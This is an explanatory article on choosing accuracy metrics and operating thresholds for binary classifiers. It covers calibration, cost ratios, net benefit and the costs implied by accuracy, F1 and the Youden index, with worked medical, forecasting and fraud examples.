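# Choosing accuracy metrics and operating thresholds for machine-learning products

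## Scores, thresholds and the four possible outcomes

A binary classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into two groups, those that probably have some condition and those that probably lack it. The condition may be a disease in a patient, a wanted person's face in a camera image or machine-written prose in a student's essay. Most products that use one flag some cases for attention and let the rest pass. People who build, buy or regulate these products want to know how good they are, and usually get a single percentage.

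That percentage depends on the quality of the model, the cases the testers collected, the formula they applied and the threshold, a setting that somebody chose after training. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial with worked scenarios, maps 22 formulas, all of which start from the same four counts.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier usually gives each case a score, a number that is higher the more likely the case is to have the condition. The product flags every case that scores at or above a threshold, also called the operating point. A positive is a case that has the condition and a negative is a case that lacks it, whether or not the product flags it. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

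Some scores are also probabilities. These scores are calibrated if they match the observed rates, so that about 30% of the cases scored at 0.30 turn out to be positive. A threshold of 10% corresponds to a 10% risk only if the scores are calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the patients would stay in the same order of risk, but no woman, whatever her actual risk, would reach the 10% threshold that doctors often use when deciding on advanced surgery.

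Clinicians chose the 10% threshold; ADNEX does not produce it. When researchers discussed thresholds with doctors in different countries, the values the doctors considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. In the terms of the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the threshold is a decision parameter, not a model parameter.

### Four counts and the formulas that use them

At a given threshold, every case has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a positive that the product flags. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a negative that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a positive that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a negative that it does not flag.

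Van Calster and colleagues give the counts for the ADNEX model on 894 women who had surgery, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer (TP) and 164 did not (FP). Of the 316 women it did not flag, 296 had benign tumours (TN) and 20 had cancer (FN). The usual metrics are ratios calculated from these counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
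|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are positive | (TP + FN) / all cases | 434 / 894 = 49% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of positives that the product flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | share of negatives that the product does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged cases that are positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 = 72% |
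| Accuracy | share of all cases that the product classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / all cases | 710 / 894 = 79% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 828 / 1,012 = 0.82 |

In ordinary speech, "accuracy" can mean any measure of how good a product is, but the metric called accuracy has only the meaning given in the table.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the number of women with cancer whom the model flagged. Sensitivity divides it by the 434 women who had cancer, and precision divides it by the 578 women whom the model flagged. A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs precision, because the doctor doesn't yet know whether she has cancer.

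Sensitivity is calculated only from positives and specificity only from negatives, so neither changes merely because the proportion of positives changes. Precision, accuracy and F1 do change, which matters when a product moves from one population to another. Baygin and colleagues held sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% and varied only the prevalence. Precision was 0.889 when half the cases were positive, but 0.008 when one in a thousand was, because false alarms come only from negatives and there were then 999 negatives for every positive.

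Accuracy responds to the mix in a simple way. It is a weighted average of the two class rates:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

When positives are rare, then, accuracy is very nearly specificity.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which lies closer to the smaller of the two, so a product cannot make up for very low precision with very high sensitivity. The formula also leaves out true negatives. When Baygin and colleagues raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000 in a table with 90 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, F1 stayed at 0.900. F1 therefore depends on which class the testers call positive. In another table from their tutorial, F1 is 0.727 with one class as positive and 0.984 with the other, while accuracy is 0.970 both ways.

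### One classifier at three thresholds

The example classifier is an invented model tested on 10,000 cases, of which 500 are positive, a prevalence of 5%. Its scores fall in four bands. Every case in a band has the same score, which equals the share of positives in that band, so the scores are calibrated.

| Band | Cases | Positives | Negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 295 | 200 | 95 | 0.678 |
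| 2 | 530 | 150 | 380 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 1,525 | 100 | 1,425 | 0.066 |
| 4 (lowest) | 7,650 | 50 | 7,600 | 0.007 |

The model ranks cases well, with 40% of the positives in a top band that holds under 3% of the cases. But no threshold will separate the positives from the negatives completely, because the top band contains 95 negatives and the bottom band contains 50 positives.

With four bands, there are three thresholds worth considering. Threshold A flags the top three bands, B flags the top two, and C flags only the top one. Any score cutoff from just above 0.007 up to 0.066 gives A, and any cutoff from just above 0.066 up to 0.283 gives B. The common software default of 0.5 gives C.

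| | A | B | C | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 2,350 | 825 | 295 | 0 |
| TP | 450 | 350 | 200 | 0 |
| FP | 1,900 | 475 | 95 | 0 |
| FN | 50 | 150 | 300 | 500 |
| TN | 7,600 | 9,025 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Precision | 19% | 42% | 68% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 93.75% | 96.05% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0 |

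The same model gives three quite different products. At A, someone has to review 2,350 flagged cases, about four in five of which are false alarms, and the product misses 50 of the 500 positives. At C, there are only 295 flagged cases, most of them real, but the product misses 300 positives. In column A, the ordinary average of 90% recall and 19% precision is about 55%, but F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.32.

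The last column describes a product with no model. It flags nobody, so it misses all 500 positives and is correct about all 9,500 negatives, for an accuracy of 95%. That is 14.5 percentage points higher than A's accuracy and 1.25 points higher than B's. The product's precision is undefined (zero divided by zero), although a software library may report 0 or 1, depending on an option the analyst sets.

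In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into one table of 2,803 forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. He also correctly predicted no tornado 2,680 times, so his accuracy was 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always predicting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%.

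Gilbert's first replacement was TP / (TP + FP + FN), which, like F1, leaves out the true negatives. It came to 0.228 for Finley's tornado forecasts. Gilbert immediately criticized it too, because its value depends on how common the event is. In the same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which came to 0.523 for the same forecasts. According to Murphy, later researchers rediscovered these measures, sometimes more than once, and forecasters still use them widely under newer names. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a web page from an Australian weather research centre, many textbooks still teach the subject with Finley's table.

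### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. For the example classifier, the points are (0.01, 0.40) for C, (0.05, 0.70) for B and (0.20, 0.90) for A. Every classifier's curve also includes (0, 0), from flagging nobody, and (1, 1), from flagging everybody.

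The straight lines between the points show the results of flagging only a random share of a band. For example, a product that flagged all of band 1 and a random half of band 2 would catch 275 positives and raise 285 false alarms, which puts it at (0.03, 0.55), halfway between C and B.

The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the whole plot to one number. It is 1 for a model that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for random guessing. If straight lines connect the points on the curve, the AUC is the sum of the areas of the trapezoids beneath them, and each trapezoid's area is its width times its average height.

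| Strip | Width | Average height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody to C | 0.01 | (0 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.20 | 0.002 |
| C to B | 0.04 | (0.40 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.55 | 0.022 |
| B to A | 0.15 | (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80 | 0.120 |
| A to flag everybody | 0.80 | (0.90 + 1) / 2 = 0.95 | 0.760 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.904 |

The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. The example classifier's test set contains 500 × 9,500 = 4,750,000 such pairs. The positive scores higher in 3,994,750 of them, and the two tie in 598,500 because they fall in the same band. The formula that Baygin and colleagues give counts each tie as half, which makes 4,294,000 out of 4,750,000, or 0.904 again. The formula printed by Van Calster and colleagues counts only pairs in which the positive scores strictly higher. That makes little difference when ties are rare,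 but the example classifier has only four distinct scores, so the formula would give 0.841.

ADNEX has an AUC of 0.911 on the 894 women, almost the same as the example classifier's. Its precision at the 10% threshold is 72%, which is higher than the example classifier's at any of its three thresholds. Nearly half of the women had cancer, whereas one in twenty of the invented cases is positive, and this proportion affects precision but not AUC.

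AUC also does not depend on the threshold. A, B and C are points on the same curve, so an AUC of 0.904 gives no reason to choose one over another.

### Choosing a metric picks a threshold

People often make that choice without noticing it, by deciding which metric they want to be high. If the makers of the example classifier go by sensitivity, they will pick A, which scores 90%, although sensitivity alone would favour flagging everybody, which scores 100%. If they go by F1, they will pick B, which scores 0.53, and if they go by accuracy, they will pick C. The choice of metric therefore affects more than reporting, since moving from A to C raises the number of missed positives from 50 to 300 and cuts the number of false alarms from 1,900 to 95.

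The same thing happens with finer scores. In one scenario, Baygin and colleagues gave 2,000 simulated cases, a tenth of them positive, scores between 0 and 1, and used a separate set of the same size to find the threshold that each of several rules would select. Maximizing F1 gave a threshold of 0.568, with 78% sensitivity and 70% precision on the 2,000 test cases. Requiring sensitivity of at least 95% gave a threshold of 0.280, and precision on the test cases fell to 35%. F1 fell from 0.738 to 0.515, so a reader who looked only at F1 would think the second result came from a much worse product, although the scores were identical.

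Whether it really is worse depends on how much harm a missed positive does compared with a false alarm, which the counts above don't measure. Yet a buyer who requires at least 95% accuracy in a contract for the example classifier has ruled out A and B without mentioning a threshold.

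## Pricing the two kinds of error

Choosing between A, B and C requires one more number, the cost ratio r, which is the harm of a missed positive divided by the harm of a false alarm. Once someone has chosen r, the threshold can be calculated from it, provided the scores are calibrated.

### What a flag leads to

Estimating r requires naming the action that a flag triggers, and "detecting ovarian cancer" doesn't name one. For a woman awaiting surgery at an oncology centre, a high ADNEX score leads to advanced instead of conservative surgery, while for a woman examined elsewhere it leads to referral to such a centre. A false alarm does different harm in each case, so r differs even though the model and the tumour are the same. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues make the general point in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019) that invasive surgery typically calls for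 a higher threshold than sending a patient for a scan.

The next step is to put a number on the harm from each of the four outcomes. Wynants and colleagues did this for ADNEX, measuring harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They set it at 95% for a missed cancer, because the diagnosis comes late and a general surgeon may operate instead of a specialist team. They set it at 15% for a cancer that the model catches, since some of these patients do badly anyway and treatment has its own risks. The figure for needlessly removing a benign tumour is 5%, for complications such as blood clots and bowel injury. For a benign tumour that doctors rightly leave alone it is 0%, because the ultrasound scan is very safe.

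Missing a positive does 95 − 15 = 80 more harm than catching it. A false alarm does 5 − 0 = 5 more harm than correctly leaving a negative unflagged, so the ratio r is 80 / 5 = 16. Leaving out the harm of 15 from a correct flag would give 95 / 5 = 19 instead.

So r also depends on how well the action works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect, and count the two as equally harmful. Among 100 people who would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents ten attacks and causes one side effect, for a net gain of nine. Among 100 people who would not, it causes one side effect and prevents nothing. Dividing nine by one gives an r of 9. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, r would be 19, because a missed patient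 would lose more benefit.

### From the cost ratio to the threshold

Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed positive r units, and take a case whose calibrated score is p. If the product flags it, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If the product lets it pass, the chance of a miss is p, so the expected cost is p × r. Flagging is cheaper when

1 − p < p × r, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + r).

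The best threshold is therefore t = 1 / (1 + r). This gives 10% for the weaker heart drug and 5% for the stronger one. With Wynants and colleagues' costs for ADNEX, it gives 1/17, or about 6%. Prevalence does not appear in the formula because a calibrated score already accounts for it.

Rearranging the formula as r = (1 − t) / t gives a person's cost ratio from their threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

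For the example classifier, the total cost at each threshold, measured in false alarms, is r × FN + FP. At r = 20, the total for A is 20 × 50 + 1,900 = 2,900.

| r | Best threshold | A | B | C | Flag nobody | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | **2,900** | 3,475 | 6,095 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 2,150 | **1,225** | 1,595 | 2,500 | 9,500 |
| 1 | 50% | 1,950 | 625 | **395** | 500 | 9,500 |

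The cheapest option in each row, in bold, is the one the formula gives. Choosing the wrong option can be expensive. At r = 1, A costs nearly four times as much as having no product, and at r = 20, C costs more than twice as much as A.

Comparing neighbouring thresholds shows where the best choice changes. Moving from B to A catches 100 more positives and adds 1,425 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if r is above 14.25, meaning that a missed positive is more than 14.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from C to B catches 150 more positives and adds 380 false alarms, which is worthwhile if r is above about 2.5. B is therefore the best of the three whether r is 6 or 9, so a rough estimate is enough in that range. Flagging everybody becomes best when r is above 152, and flagging nobody when r is below about 0.5.

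### Net benefit and decision curves

Total cost is awkward to compare across studies, because it grows with the number of cases. Medical researchers more often report net benefit, which Vickers and a colleague introduced in 2006:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases, and t / (1 − t), the odds of the threshold, equals 1/r. Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to a trader's net profit, with true positives as income, false alarms as spending, and the odds as the exchange rate between them. At r = 5, B has a net benefit of 0.035 − 0.0475 / 5 = 0.0255, which is equivalent to catching 255 of the 500 positives with no false alarms.

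The formula accounts for missed positives indirectly, since each one means one fewer true positive. The total cost equals r × (positives − n × net benefit), which for B is 5 × (500 − 255) = 1,225, as in the table. So at a given r, the option with the highest net benefit always has the lowest cost.

A model also has to beat the two policies that need no model. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0. Flagging everybody has a net benefit of prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t). Both can be serious options: urologists routinely biopsy every man whose level of PSA, a protein in the blood, is raised. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for the model and for both baselines. For the example classifier, five points on the curve are:

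| Threshold t | r | Example classifier | Flag everybody | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.043 (A) | 0.040 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 (A) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.030 (B) | −0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.023 (B) | −0.188 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.011 (C) | −0.900 | 0 |

The model beats both baselines in every row, but only narrowly at 1%, because someone that worried about missing a positive would do almost as well by flagging everybody. Vickers and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a hypothetical study of men with raised PSA, a tenth of whom have dangerous cancers. The model is the best option except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where biopsying every man is slightly better. They think such a low threshold would be hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for skin biopsy, which is much safer.

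Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that a model has a higher net benefit than flagging nobody exactly when its precision is higher than t. It has a higher net benefit than flagging everybody exactly when the share of positives among the unflagged cases is lower than t. B has a precision of 42%, so it does better than flagging nobody at r = 5, where t is 17%, but worse at r = 1, where t is 50%.

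The same test works on money. *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value*, by the consultant Eric Siegel in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an imaginary bank with 100 million card transactions a year, of which 100,000 are fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs the bank $500, so without a model it loses $50 million. Each legitimate payment it blocks costs $100, because the customer may start using another card. In Siegel's spreadsheet in *How much does card fraud detection save a bank?*, the bank holds the 200,000 riskiest transactions, of which 60,000 are frauds. The 140,000 false alarms cost $14 million and the 40,000 missed frauds cost $20 million, so the model saves $16 million, even though its accuracy is 99.8%, compared with 99.9% for approving every transaction.

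Here r is 5 and t is 16.7%, and the held transactions have a precision of 30%, so holding them is better than holding none. But 30% is an average. If the least suspicious of the 200,000 have only a 5% chance of being fraud, the bank would save more by letting those through, and if they have a 25% chance, it should probably hold more transactions.

### ADNEX at a 10% threshold

Van Calster and colleagues worked through net benefit on the 894 women whose counts appear in the previous section. A 10% threshold means r = 9, or accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets one. From the model's counts at that threshold, its net benefit was

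414 / 894 − (164 / 894) × (1 / 9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443.

Giving no woman advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0. Giving it to all 894 would treat 434 cancers and 460 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428, which is high because nearly half of these women had cancer. The model's net benefit of 0.443 is only about 0.014 higher, equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no extra unnecessary surgery.

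Where the usual policy is to treat everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the gain as interventions avoided. ADNEX spared 296 women with benign tumours an advanced operation but missed 20 cancers. At r = 9, those 20 cancers offset 180 of the spared operations. The remaining 116 are equivalent to 13 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women with no additional missed cancers. This figure is the 0.014 gain multiplied by 9, and it is much easier to explain to a surgeon.

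The 10% threshold falls within the 5% to 40% range that clinicians considered reasonable. That range corresponds to values of r from 19 down to 1.5. A doctor at 5% would accept 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, and a doctor at 40% would accept three for every two cancers. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either baseline throughout the range, so these doctors could all agree to use the model even though they would disagree about which women should have the bigger operation.

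### When the scores are not calibrated

The formula t = 1 / (1 + r) holds only for calibrated scores. Suppose a programming error divided all the example classifier's scores by ten. At r = 20, the formula gives a threshold of 4.8%, and only the top band would reach it. The product would behave like C and cost 6,095 instead of 2,900.

Hoessly explains that overly high scores pull low-risk cases into the flagged group and can make a model worse than flagging nobody, especially when the threshold is above the prevalence. If band 2 of the example classifier had a score of 0.55 instead of 0.283, a team with r = 1 would flag it and end up with B, at a cost of 625, compared with 500 for flagging nobody. Hoessly also explains that overly low scores leave high-risk cases unflagged and can make a model worse than flagging everybody, mostly at thresholds below the prevalence.

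ADNEX's scores were too low for the 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than the model predicted. One remedy is to recalibrate, using cases with known outcomes to convert each score into a realistic probability. Van Calster and colleagues did this by fitting a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, that predicts cancer from the original score. For the example classifier with its scores divided by ten, looking up the share of positives in each score band would be enough.

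The alternative is to leave the scores unchanged, try every cutoff on cases with known outcomes, and keep the one with the lowest total harm at the chosen r. When Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX at r = 9, the best cutoff was 6% instead of 10%. The average harm per woman, measured in units of one unnecessary operation, fell from 0.385 to 0.355.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that searching for the best threshold amounts to recalibrating the model and then applying the formula. But recalibration is more useful if r might later change, because the search has to be redone for each new value. The search result also depends on chance features of the sample, so it needs checking on fresh data. For example, after Van Calster and colleagues had recalibrated ADNEX, the cutoff with the lowest weighted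 error was 15%, although the formula gives 10%.

### When staff can handle only so many cases

The formula is for independent decisions, where flagging one case takes nothing away from another. Decisions often aren't independent. Flores and colleagues distinguish independent decisions from those with a fixed budget, such as allocating intensive care beds, where only the K highest-scoring cases can receive the action. With a fixed budget, the staffing or the number of beds determines K, which sets the threshold.

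If reviewers can look at only 500 of the example classifier's 10,000 cases, they should take all 295 cases in the top band and 205 from band 2, which would give them about 258 positives and 242 false alarms. If they instead set the product to A and reviewed 500 of its 2,350 flags in no particular order, they would find about 96 positives. A low threshold doesn't make up for a shortage of reviewers, and it can do harm if it hides the order of the scores.

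The limit of 500 reviews can raise the total cost, by an amount that depends on r. At r = 5 the total cost is 1,452, compared with 1,225 for B with enough staff. At r = 20 it is 5,082, compared with 2,900 for A. A manager should compare that gap with the cost of hiring. Keeping the limit at 500 amounts to assuming that r is about 2.5, the value at which band 2 is only just worth reviewing. The limit is only a maximum, and at r = 1 the best choice is still C, which leaves 205 reviews unused.

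*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) describes a Stanford Hospital model that estimated a newly admitted patient's risk of dying within 12 months. A high score led doctors to offer advance care planning, a conversation about the patient's wishes for treatment if they become too ill to decide. The cost of each outcome was health spending over six months, taken mostly from a trial of palliative care. A patient who needed the conversation cost $28,613 if they had it and $37,085 if they didn't. A patient who didn't need it cost $14,970 with it and $11,646 without. Missing a patient therefore costs $8,472 and a false alarm costs $3,324, so r is about 2.5 and the best threshold for a calibrated model is about 28%.

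That threshold would be right if doctors could act on every flag. Jung and colleagues simulated 5,000 days of admissions, using 178 patients whose charts an experienced nurse had reviewed, and limited how many patients a day could have the conversation. The service admitted an average of 9.4 patients a day, and about 2.7 of them needed the conversation, judging by the nurse's reviews. If there is time for only one conversation a day, a second or third correct flag brings no benefit. The simulations also included patients who refused the conversation or went home before it.

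Limited capacity and early discharge both substantially reduced the model's benefit. Following up with missed patients after discharge recovered some of it, and Jung and colleagues concluded that a hospital with money for only one improvement would probably gain more from outpatient follow-up than from extra inpatient capacity. They did not include a better model among the options they compared, and the AUC of 0.86 would have been the same in every scenario.

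Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit that remains under such limits the realized net benefit, and give formulas for calculating it before a hospital starts using a model. In their intensive care example, a hard limit of three beds reduces the net benefit. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of it, but a false alarm in a converted bed carries a higher penalty. In effect, the hospital then uses a lower threshold while ordinary beds are free and a higher one once they are full.

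### Objections to putting a price on errors

Every threshold implies a cost ratio, even when nobody names one. Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy, for example, amounts to setting r at 1. The most common objection to naming a ratio is that nobody knows the costs. A reader of Siegel's article reasonably asked how a bank could arrive at $100 for an annoyed customer, and Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable cost data are rarely available and may not carry over from one place or period to another. But Vickers and colleagues argue that if nobody can tell whether a 40% risk is high or low, the model can't guide a decision.

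People can usually give a range. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the largest number of false alarms someone would tolerate to find one true case, and getting a sensible upper and lower answer. The results can then be shown for the whole range. For the example classifier, any range that falls between 3 and 14 leads to B, so further argument about r would not change the choice.

Siegel made a similar calculation for a bank in *Predictive AI Must Be Valuated* (Machine Learning Times, September 2025). He assumed that a wrongly blocked payment costs $75 and that a fraud costs its full amount. The bank would then save the most, about $26 million a quarter, by blocking the riskiest 2.94% of transactions. The best share to block falls to 2.62% if fraud costs the bank only 80% of the amount, and rises to 3.47% if a wrong block costs $50. The estimated savings ranged from $20 million to $28.6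 million, so uncertainty about costs affected the size of the gain more than it affected the best threshold.

A harder objection is that r differs from person to person. A younger patient with small children may want a biopsy at a risk that an older patient would ignore. Professional bodies disagree too. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and a US government task force later set a higher threshold. For tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, Flores and colleagues found recommended thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%, which imply values of r from about 59 down to 32.

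Where there is time to talk, it is best to show people the calibrated score and let them apply their own threshold. Wynants and colleagues note that couples with fertility problems can make good use of an estimated chance of pregnancy without being sorted into groups. That won't work for a card payment or an emergency room, where the product must use one threshold for everybody, but the range of reasonable thresholds can at least guide the choice of model. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk by averaging the cost of errors over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the range doctors use. A model they had tuned to a 2% threshold did best in that range, with an average cost about 18% lower than the others, though it did worst when they averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

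Costs can also vary by case. If a wrong block costs $75 and a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, the formula gives a threshold of 7% for a $1,000 payment and 75% for a $25 one, so no single threshold is right for both. Partly for this reason, the payments industry has its own measure. *Value Detection Rate* (Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore, 2023) describes it as counting the money that fraud prevention saves, unlike the metrics in academic papers.

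The hardest objection to answer is that the people who set r may not be the ones who suffer from the errors. The bank's $75 is the business it loses when a customer switches cards, and doesn't include the customer's embarrassment at the till. Jung and colleagues' $8,472 measures spending, although the purpose of the conversation is to respect what the patient wants. They say their method would work equally well with other units, such as the amount of unwanted care avoided, but they had no such estimates. Using a range of values doesn't solve this, because the bank's managers may choose a range that leaves out every value a cardholder would choose.

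Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' judgements tend to differ from patients', and that the patients' views ultimately matter more. They also recommend counting monetary costs to society as a whole, including time off work, not just costs to the hospital. No formula can make anyone follow this good advice, but arithmetic can put a figure on a disagreement about where to set the threshold. In Siegel's example, blocking 2.33% of transactions instead of 2.94% would cut wrong blocks from 72,000 to 35,000 a quarter and reduce the bank's savings by about $1 million. That is roughly $27 for each wrong block avoided, and people outside the bank can judge whether it is worth paying.

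## What accuracy, F1 and sensitivity assume about costs

A team that picks the threshold with the highest accuracy, F1 or Youden index accepts a value of r. It can calculate that value with a little algebra and compare it with what the errors actually cost.

### Accuracy

Accuracy sets r at 1, because a missed positive and a false alarm lower it by the same amount.

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. This is reasonable when neither is worse, for example when a program sorts scanned pages into two archives and a clerk has to move each misplaced page. Flores and colleagues point out that judging sentencing decisions by accuracy equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release, which most legal and ethical traditions reject. In prostate cancer screening, a miss can end in death and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, yet accuracy gives the two errors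 the same weight.

Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers, with a share above 50%.

### Balanced accuracy and the Youden index

Testers often give up on accuracy when positives are rare, because a product that flags nobody scores so well. A common replacement is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is only 50% for such a product. The Youden index, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is the same measure on a different scale, and the two always favour the same threshold. (It is also Peirce's formula from 1884, which W. J. Youden published again in 1950.)

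In the example classifier's test set, each missed positive lowers sensitivity by 1/500 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,500. A miss therefore counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. In general,

r = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence,

and the best threshold for calibrated scores is the prevalence itself, here 5%. The Youden index is 0.70 at A, 0.65 at B and 0.39 at C, so it selects A.

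Youden wrote that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when prevalence is 50%. In Smits's made-up example, a test has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, one with a prevalence of 25% and the other with 75%. The Youden index selects the same cutoff in both, which weights a missed patient three times as heavily as a false alarm in the first group but only a third as heavily in the second. Smits finds it hard to believe that an oncologist would care less about a missed lung cancer in a man than in a woman just because the disease is more common in men.

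The Youden index can weight errors very differently from clinicians. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, with 434 cancers and 460 benign tumours, it sets r at about 1.06 and the threshold at 49%, which is above the 5% to 40% range that clinicians considered reasonable.

Smits objects only to using the Youden index by default. A high r makes sense when a health system screens for a rare disease and a flag only sends people to a doctor, while a low r makes sense when the disease is common among the people tested and a flag leads to invasive procedures. The index moves in the right direction in both situations. Using it by default is still common. For example, *Machine learning optimization of obstructive sleep apnea screening*, which describes a model validated on 189 patients from 2025, reports sensitivity, specificity and predictive values at thresholds that maximize the index, although it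 also includes a decision curve.

### Sensitivity or specificity alone

Judging a product by sensitivity alone sets r to infinity, which gives false alarms no weight, so a product can score 100% by flagging everybody. Judging it by specificity alone sets r to 0, which gives missed cases no weight, so flagging nobody scores 100%. The two figures should therefore be reported together, at the same threshold.

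The last condition matters because the makers of the example classifier could truthfully advertise "sensitivity up to 90%, specificity up to 99%", even though no threshold gives both. The 90% sensitivity comes from A, where specificity is 80%, and the 99% specificity comes from C, where sensitivity is 40%.

A minimum sensitivity has the same flaw in a milder form. Van Calster and colleagues say that requiring at least 90% sensitivity can lead to very different thresholds depending on the specificity and the prevalence, although the requirement seems reasonable at face value. For the example classifier, going from 70% to 90% sensitivity means moving from B to A, which adds 14.25 false alarms for each extra positive found. Going from 90% to 95% means flagging a random half of band 4. This adds 3,825 flagged cases, of which only 25 are positive, or 152 false alarms for each extra positive. A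 buyer who raises the minimum from 90% to 95% probably doesn't know that the number of false alarms per extra positive has gone up more than tenfold.

### The cost ratio inside F1

F1 combines precision and sensitivity, so flagging everyone doesn't push it to 100%. The cost ratio it assumes is harder to see. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best achievable F1.

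A short version of the argument starts by rewriting the formula. Since 2TP + FP + FN is the same as (TP + FN) + (TP + FP),

F1 = 2TP / (number of positives + number flagged).

F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged cases and actual positives. The number of actual positives is fixed, so flagging one more case with calibrated score p adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is higher than the average. F1 is therefore highest when the threshold is half the maximum F1.

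Putting t = F1 / 2 into r = (1 − t) / t gives

r = (2 − F1) / F1.

The example classifier's best F1 is 0.53, at B. Half of that, about 0.26, lies between band 2's score of 0.283 and band 3's 0.066, as it should. The implied r is about 2.8. Band 2 stops being worth flagging when r falls below 2.5, only slightly lower, so C comes close to B with an F1 of 0.50.

The value of 2.8 follows from how good the model is, and nobody chose it. A model whose best F1 is 0.9 has an implied r of 1.2, and one whose best F1 is 0.2 has an implied r of 9. But a hospital's costs don't change when a supplier delivers a better model. Lipton and colleagues also contrast F1 with ordinary cost-based decisions, in which the cutoff depends only on the costs of the errors and not on how the classifier performs on other cases.

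Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold that maximizes it for calibrated scores is never above 50%. Maximizing F1 therefore means weighting a miss at least as heavily as a false alarm (r is never below 1), so F1 is the wrong metric for any product whose false alarms do more harm than its misses.

The threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues consider a case with a 10% chance of being positive. If that is the highest probability in its batch, maximizing F1 means flagging it. In a large batch where every other case has a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the same case is not flagged. That makes little sense for a patient, whose need for a scan doesn't depend on which other patients are in the batch.

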